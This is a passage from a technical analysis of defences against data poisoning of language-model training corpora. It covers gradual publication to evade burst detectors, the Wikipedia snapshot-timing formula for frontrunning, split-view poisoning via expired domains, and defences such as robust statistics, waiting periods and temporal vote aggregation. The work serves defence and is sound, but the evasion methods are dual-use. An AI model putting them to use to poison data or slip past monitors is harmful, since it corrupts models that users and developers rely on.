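Rewording hides which documents belong together, while gradual publication shifts the baseline against which bursts are measured. Engineers who monitor computer networks studied this second problem long before people worried about it in language models. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examined a detector for unusual traffic, using data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main sites. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in the traffic, and raised an alarm when traffic departed too far from them. Because normal traffic changes, the detector relearned these patterns every week from the previous week's data, after discarding anything it had flagged.

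In the week before sending a flood of traffic across the network, the simulated attacker added extra traffic along the same route so that the detector would learn to accept large swings there. The detector missed 3.67% of floods when trained on clean data, and 28% when the extra traffic had raised the average load on the affected links by 10%, although this attacker could see the traffic at only one point. Giving the detector more patterns to learn did not help, as Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had already found in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*.

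An attacker with one week had to raise the average load by about 18% to make the detector miss half of all floods, but one who raised it by only 5% a week got the same result in three weeks. When the load rose slowly, the detector rejected only about 5% of the extra traffic before retraining, so using it to clean its own training data gave little protection. Rubinstein and colleagues ran the gradual test on simulated traffic, because the real traffic varied too much for the detector to work reliably from week to week even without an attack.

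The same thing can happen to a count of documents. Suppose a group of pages on one subject normally gains 100 documents a month, and the monitor raises an alarm when a month exceeds 1.5 times the mean of the previous three. Someone then publishes enough to make the total grow by 15% a month:

| Month | New documents | Mean of previous three months | Count divided by that mean | Count divided by the original 100 |
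|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 100 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 132 | 105 | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 152 | 116 | 1.31 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 231 | 176 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| 12 | 535 | 407 | 1.31 | 5.35 |

The monthly count has more than quintupled, but its ratio to the moving average levels off at 1.31, so the alarm never goes off. A sudden jump to 535 would have triggered it immediately. The developer is also worse off than the network's operator in one respect, because the roughly 2,100 extra documents published over the year are themselves the poison, whereas the extra traffic on the network was only preparation for the flood.

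The remedy in *Antidote* comes from robust statistics, which uses measures that a few extreme values cannot move far. It replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. Suppose a cluster's daily counts for a week are 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, 40 and 1. Two alarm limits for the following week would be:

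- mean + 3 standard deviations = 7.3 + 3 × 14.4 = 51
- median + 3 × 1.486 × MAD = 2 + 3 × 1.486 × 1 = 6.5

The factor 1.486 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. With the first limit, one busy day would let a second burst of up to 50 documents go undetected, while with the second limit, seven documents would be enough to trigger an alarm.

Rubinstein and colleagues combined such measures with an alarm threshold that allows for frequent large values. For any given amount of extra traffic, the new detector missed about half as many floods as the old one. After the load had grown by 2% a week for ten weeks, the new detector missed fewer than 20% of floods, while the old one missed more than 50%.

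These results only partly apply to documents. A median resists occasional extremes, but each month's count in the table is a little higher than the last, so the median rises too. Dividing each count by the median of the previous three months gives 1.32, which is no better than 1.31. The MAD also fails in clusters that receive no documents on most days, because the median and the MAD are then both zero and a single new page would trigger an alarm. A developer would have to count over longer periods or set a minimum limit.

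The fixed baseline described earlier does better here, since the count passes 1.5 times the original 100 in the third month. It can still miss slower growth. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) reports a sharp limit below which fixed-baseline detectors classified drift in simulated robots' sensor readings as normal.

Another protection is to limit how much any one party can influence the baseline. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* calculates how far an attacker can shift a different kind of detector that keeps relearning. The attack is effective without constraints, but suitable outside constraints can make it arbitrarily difficult. The paper considers, for example, an attacker who controls only part of the traffic. For a corpus, the nearest equivalent might be a cap on how many documents a group of connected domains can add to the baseline. The cap works only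 if the connections can be found, and an attacker will try to hide them.

### Sources with a good record

Provenance checks use a source's history to help judge its new documents. Building a real history takes years, but an attacker can buy an old domain or account, or comment on somebody else's page.

In the earlier illustration, a burst test and an independent provenance check together found 72 of 100 hostile clusters. If half of the campaigns used established sources that pass the provenance check, the two tests would find only 36. The roughly 100 false alarms would remain, so the share of alarms that are real would fall from 42% to 26%.

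An attacker can also poison training data through a developer's own product. In one version of the attack that Furukawa and Oprea studied, the attacker only types requests into the company's chatbot, and the chatbot writes the responses that later become training data. A provenance check would trace each response to the company's own model. This version was weaker than the one in which the attacker wrote both sides of the conversation. In the same 14-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of questions leaked almost word for word from 2.38% to 3.49%, compared with 8.44% for the stronger version.

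A source's good record should therefore count as evidence about its old documents, but only as weak evidence about its new ones. Some sites change subject abruptly after they are sold, which gives them away. An attacker can avoid this by staying on the site's usual subject, for example by praising a printer on an office-equipment forum. It would be more suspicious if a dozen unrelated forums all started to recommend the same printer.

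### What still limits the attacker

Generating 300 versions of an article costs almost nothing, but publishing them costs more because each needs a page on some site. Putting them all on a few domains recreates the links that a coordination graph can find. Spreading them out requires more domains, accounts or established sites, which take money or time to get. Publishing them gradually adds months in which a search company, a site owner or a journalist may notice.

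The attacker also cannot be sure that the text will reach a model. If the 300 rewritten articles escaped deduplication but were otherwise kept at the same rate as the average page in the Olmo 3 pipeline, about 15 of them would enter the training mix. Fluent articles would probably be kept more often. Outsiders usually cannot see the finished corpus, so they may have to wait for the model's release to find out whether the attack worked.

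Poisoned documents must have something in common, or the model has nothing consistent to learn. In indirect poisoning, the texts need not share any visible content, but they must all push the model towards the same response. In belief manipulation, they share a claim, however the attacker words it. A developer could have a language model list the main claims in each new document, then count how often each claim appears and on which domains. Doing this for a whole crawl would take far more computation than MinHash, so it would suit a short list of subjects that are likely to attract campaigns. A repeated claim can also be honest, as when many customers praise a good printer, so the developer would still need evidence of who had published it.

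## Using dates to limit damage when detection fails

An attacker who rewords every document, publishes slowly and uses established sites may get past every test for suspicious text. The developer will usually still know when each document arrived. With those dates, the developer can hold new text back for a while before training on it, or limit how much any one period can influence a model, without knowing which documents are poisoned.

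### Two attacks that depend on timing

Carlini and colleagues described two ways to exploit the gap between the moment someone checks a page and the moment a dataset captures it. In frontrunning, the attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before the snapshot program copies it, so that editors undo the change too late. At the time, the program started on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in order of their ID numbers, at nearly the same speed each time. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published live progress reports. An attacker could therefore predict when the program would reach an article:

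predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of last snapshot)

Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. In 18 months of edits, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid. From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, partly because smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and are easier to predict. They made no test edits, and they expected bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below these estimates.

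Their other attack, split-view poisoning, works on datasets that contain only a list of web addresses. Each user downloads the content separately, perhaps years after the dataset's makers looked at it. If a domain on the list has expired, an attacker can buy it and serve different content there. When COYO-700M, a list of 747 million captioned images, came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. The researchers bought a few domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

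### Random order, waiting periods and file hashes

Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies for frontrunning. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. Editors undo half of all bad edits within about five minutes, but slow cases raise the average to 2.5 hours. If the snapshot takes 24 hours and the order is random, the chance of copying an article before a bad edit is undone is 2.5/24, or about 10%. This is higher than the 6.5% above only because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate that assumes large errors in the attacker's timing.

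The other remedy is to wait before releasing the snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot.

For split-view poisoning, the dataset's makers can publish a hash of each file. The user's software computes the hash again after downloading and discards any file that doesn't match.

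| Remedy | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Random snapshot order | Edits timed to the minute | Edits that stay up all day or that the attacker keeps restoring |
| Waiting period with corrections | Edits that moderators notice in time | Subtle changes, and changes to articles few people watch |
| File hashes | Changes made after the dataset's makers saved the file | Poison that was already there |

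Checking hashes also rejects a lot of harmless material. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still online, although Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had attacked the dataset.

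Six of the datasets they examined now include hashes, and the most popular download program can check them, though the check is optional. Three later datasets were released without hashes. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends hashes, random snapshot order and a review period before release.

Wikipedia's snapshots have changed too, though apparently not in response. Wikimedia (2026) stopped the mid-month snapshots in January, so an attacker has one opportunity a month instead of two. It also published a new set of files, which it recommends on its download page over the older XML files. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes the new files as coming from a stored table of page histories. The prediction formula may not work on them, but the old system still produces a popular file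 of current articles. Wikimedia's public notes on the change mention neither random order nor a waiting period. A developer could add its own waiting period by downloading the page histories a month late and leaving out edits that editors had since undone.

These remedies help much less with an ordinary web crawl. Everyone who downloads a Common Crawl snapshot gets the same saved pages, so a hash can confirm that nobody has altered the files since, but not that a page was free of poisoned content when the crawler saved it. Carlini and colleagues point out that the web has no trusted original version and no editor who reviews every change, and that a page can change completely for legitimate reasons.

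They suggest trusting a claim only if it appears on many different websites, and the NSA's guidance repeats the idea. That advice is risky when the threat is a burst of near-duplicate documents, because the 300 printer articles on 60 domains would easily pass the test, while an honest review on one small site would fail. The test works only if the developer counts independent owners instead of websites, which requires the same evidence of common origin that a burst monitor needs.

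### Making every new document wait

A developer can still apply the waiting period to the web as a whole. Unlike the hold on a flagged cluster described earlier, this one would cover all new documents, whether or not they looked suspicious. With a 90-day period, it might work like this:

1. The crawler saves a page and records its first-seen date.
2. The page stays out of the training corpus for 90 days.
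3. The crawler visits it again. If the page has gone or its owner has removed the text, the developer leaves it out.
4. The developer checks the remaining pages against newly exposed campaigns and clusters that have grown in the meantime.

The second visit helps because, in the meantime, moderators delete spam comments, owners repair hacked pages, and researchers and journalists expose whole networks, sometimes quickly. The 37 imitation local-news sites that NPR investigated went up on 15 September 2026, and the Hanover Institute began publishing on 6 August. Reporters exposed both in less than four months, so a four-month wait would have given a developer time to exclude them. Such a wait would have helped less with the Pravda network, whose oldest sites date from around 2014, because Viginum did not expose it until 2024.

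If nobody finds the poison, the wait only postpones its effect. Suppose an attacker publishes 250 documents evenly over a year and the developer then collects the training data. A 90-day wait would keep out the most recent 62 or so and let in the other 188. The excluded documents would be eligible for the next model. An attacker can also plan for the delay, since keeping a page online for another three months costs very little.

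A waiting period for new pages leaves the model knowing less about recent events. If data collection ended on 1 December 2026 with a 90-day wait, the model would learn nothing from pages that first appeared after 2 September, including reports of the US midterm election results. About a third of the pages in the August 2026 crawl had new addresses and would have to wait. A developer could use a shorter wait for news and software security, or let the finished model search the web, but each option gives attackers another way to reach the model. No published study appears to have measured how much poison a one-month or three-month wait would remove from a web crawl.

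### Comparing a page with its earlier self

A waiting period based on a page's age would miss a comment added yesterday to a ten-year-old article. Graf and colleagues proposed comparing crawls, which could flag such a page as riskier, but they did not test this.

The comparison needs the saved HTML, not just the extracted text. If a paragraph appears in the August copy but not the July one, and the HTML marks it as a comment, the developer can give that paragraph its own first-seen date. The developer can then keep the article in the corpus and delay only the new comment, rather than lose good text by rejecting the whole page over a few lines.

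About 1.4 billion pages in the August crawl had addresses that Common Crawl had visited before. If 3.4% have comments, as in Graf and colleagues' sample, that leaves about 48 million pages to compare. Most new comments would be harmless, so a developer could flag only similar comments that appeared on many old pages between the same two crawls. The comparison cannot help with a page the crawler has never saved before. It also dates a comment less precisely when the previous copy is several years old, because the comment could have appeared at any time since.

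Graf and colleagues also suggest removing all comments, or filtering them separately by quality and age. Removing them would block this route completely, but it would also discard every useful answer that visitors left under articles.

### Measuring an attack by time instead of volume

Waiting delays poison but does not limit what it can do once it enters the corpus. Wang and Feizi approached that problem by asking how long an attack lasts instead of how many documents it contains. They define two measures:

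earliness = last month of data collection − first poisoned month + 1

duration = last poisoned month − first poisoned month + 1

If data collection ends in December and the attacker publishes from August to October, the earliness is five months and the duration is three. Both numbers stay the same whether the attacker publishes 300 documents or 3 million. These measures are useful on the web, where an attacker can easily add documents but can't publish them retroactively. The definitions also cover honest documents that an attacker removes.

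This approach assumes that attackers cannot set a document's date. That assumption is safer for the date a crawler first saw the document than for the date printed on it. Attackers can still choose when to publish. If a crawler finds a document late, the attack counts as starting on the date in the crawler's records. But irregular crawling can make the attack look longer than it was, since 300 pages published on one day might arrive over three monthly crawls.

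If the developer dates a whole page by its first crawl, text added later will get too early a date. A comment planted in 2026 could be dated 2016, and a new owner's text on an expired domain could get an old date in the same way. The developer has to date the text itself, which requires comparing crawls.

### A vote among monthly models

Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, trains a separate model on each period's data and takes a vote among the most recent models. Suppose a developer keeps 24 monthly models that sort news headlines into categories. An attack that began eight months before the end of data collection can affect only the latest eight models, because the other 16 were trained on earlier data.

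To find out whether a prediction is safe, the developer assumes the worst, which is that all eight affected models vote for the same wrong category. The prediction is guaranteed if, among the 16 unaffected models:

votes for the winner ≥ votes for any rival + 8

If the tie-breaking rule favours the rival, the winner needs one more vote. With a single rival category, the results are:

| Vote among the 16 unaffected models | Worst result after all 24 vote | Guaranteed? |
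|---|---|---|
| 13 to 3 | 13 to 11 | Yes |
| 12 to 4 | 12 to 12 | Only if the tie-breaking rule favours the winner |
| 11 to 5 | 11 to 13 | No |

An 11 to 5 vote might still survive a real attack, because the poison might not change all eight models, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. Eleven votes would be enough if no other category had more than two of the remaining five.

The developer can calculate from the votes alone how early an attack would have had to begin to change a given prediction. This doesn't require knowing whether an attack has happened, so the same calculation works after someone discovers one.

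Guaranteeing a result against attacks of limited duration is harder than against attacks of limited earliness, because the attack could have happened at any point in the two years. The developer has to check every eight-month period and make sure the winner would stay the same in the worst case. This is harder still when each model is trained on several months of data. If each model used three months, an eight-month attack could affect ten models.

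### What the headline test showed

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines in 41 categories, published over 71 months. They used the last 35 months for testing and predicted each month's categories with models trained only on earlier headlines. Their baseline, a single model trained on the latest month, was right 54.09% of the time.

With 24 monthly models, accuracy fell only slightly. Relative to that accuracy, a sizable share of predictions were both correct and guaranteed against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months before data collection ended, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The researchers calculated these guarantees from the votes of models trained on clean data and ran no attacks. Even without an attack, the models misclassified nearly half of the headlines, and a guarantee is of little use for those.

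The test also shows why votes from older models are unreliable on some subjects. When Wang and Feizi trained one model on the latest 12 months of data instead of the latest month, its accuracy fell from 59.00% to 25.56% on world news but rose from 52.30% to 62.26% on travel. Adding more monthly models protects against longer attacks, but some of the votes then come from models trained only on old news.

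The guarantee fails completely if the attacker starts early enough. Even if all 24 models would otherwise agree, an attack that began 12 months ahead could produce a tie, and one that began 13 months ahead could win the vote. The attacker might need only about ten documents a month, or 250 over two years. Many burst tests would miss that rate, and starting two years ahead would let the documents reach every model.

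According to the NSA's guidance, slow changes are more likely to be natural drift, and abrupt ones are more likely to come from someone trying to compromise the model. This is a reasonable first guess, but a developer who treated it as a rule would stop looking for attackers who make changes slowly.

### Why the method does not carry over to language models

Choosing one of 41 categories is much simpler than writing a paragraph. Two unpoisoned language models can give the same answer in different words, so a vote on whole answers would rarely produce a majority. The models could vote on one token at a time instead, but each chosen token affects the ones after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that a guarantee for the tenth token is useless if an attacker can change the second.

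Another obstacle is compute, because all 24 models would have to run for every token. Each model would also have to learn language from a month of new text. If the Olmo 3 pipeline kept the 0.7 billion new pages in the August crawl at its overall rate, about 27 million would remain, which is less than 1% of the web pages in Olmo 3's training mix.

Wang and Feizi avoided most of this training by using one existing language model, RoBERTa, to turn headlines into numbers. They trained only a small classifier for each month. A developer could train one large model and fine-tune 24 copies on different months, but the guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning. Poison in the original web corpus would affect all 24 copies, and they could all give the same false answer.

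### Later guarantees for generated text

Ghitu and Wicker have extended voting to text generation, with a limit on the number of poisoned examples instead of on time. They divide a dataset into separate parts, train a model on each, and have the models vote on the next token. In the worst case, one poisoned example corrupts one model and moves its vote from the leading token to the runner-up. The leader therefore needs a margin of at least 2k + 1 votes to be safe against k poisoned examples. If 70 of 100 models vote for the leader and 20 for the runner-up, the result is safe against 24 poisoned examples.

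They distinguish stability, a guarantee that an attacker cannot change the output at all, from validity, a guarantee that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity matters more for a chatbot, since some changes of wording are harmless. In tests on models that choose software tools, they could guarantee validity with up to 0.5% of the dataset poisoned. Voting also cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The experiments cover training done after training on the main web corpus, and running so many models still takes a lot of compute.

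This kind of guarantee would be impractical against 250 poisoned web documents. If each one landed in a different part of the dataset, the vote would need at least 501 models, even if all of them would have agreed without the poison. If the data were divided by month instead, 250 documents that all arrived in August could corrupt only the August model. No published work appears to have combined voting with monthly division for generated text, and the method would still fail against an attacker who published poisoned documents every month.

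*TiMoE* (2025) describes the closest design for language models, in which separate models are trained on data from different time periods and their predictions are combined to answer a question. To keep answers from using information from the future, the system leaves out every model trained on data later than the year the question is about. A developer who discovered a poisoning campaign could also use this method to leave out the models trained on data from the affected period, without retraining the others.

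While the poison remained undiscovered, however, this design would give no guarantee. *TiMoE* averages the logarithms of the models' probabilities instead of counting votes, which lets one very confident model outweigh many others. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted models give the right word a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. If the tenth gives the right word one chance in a trillion and the wrong one nearly 1, the average scores are:

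- right word: 0.9 × ln(0.9) + 0.1 × ln(10⁻¹²) = −2.86
- wrong word: 0.9 × ln(0.1) + 0.1 × ln(1) = −2.07

The wrong word wins because it has the higher score, even though nine of the ten models ranked the right word higher. A simple vote would have chosen the right word.

Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study models that keep learning after release. They calculate limits on the damage from attackers who watch a model learn and adjust their poison in response. Attackers can do this when a company trains its model on feedback from users. Regular model releases would let an attacker on the open web do the same, but more slowly.

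*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attackers by how often they poison the tasks a model learns in sequence. An attack is infrequent if the number of poisoned tasks stays below a fixed limit however long training continues, as when someone poisons three monthly updates and stops. It is frequent if that number grows in proportion to time, as when someone poisons every fourth update indefinitely. A large enough set of monthly models could outvote those poisoned by an infrequent attack. Under a frequent attack, adding more months of data also adds more poisoned models, so a developer cannot rely on time alone to dilute the attack.
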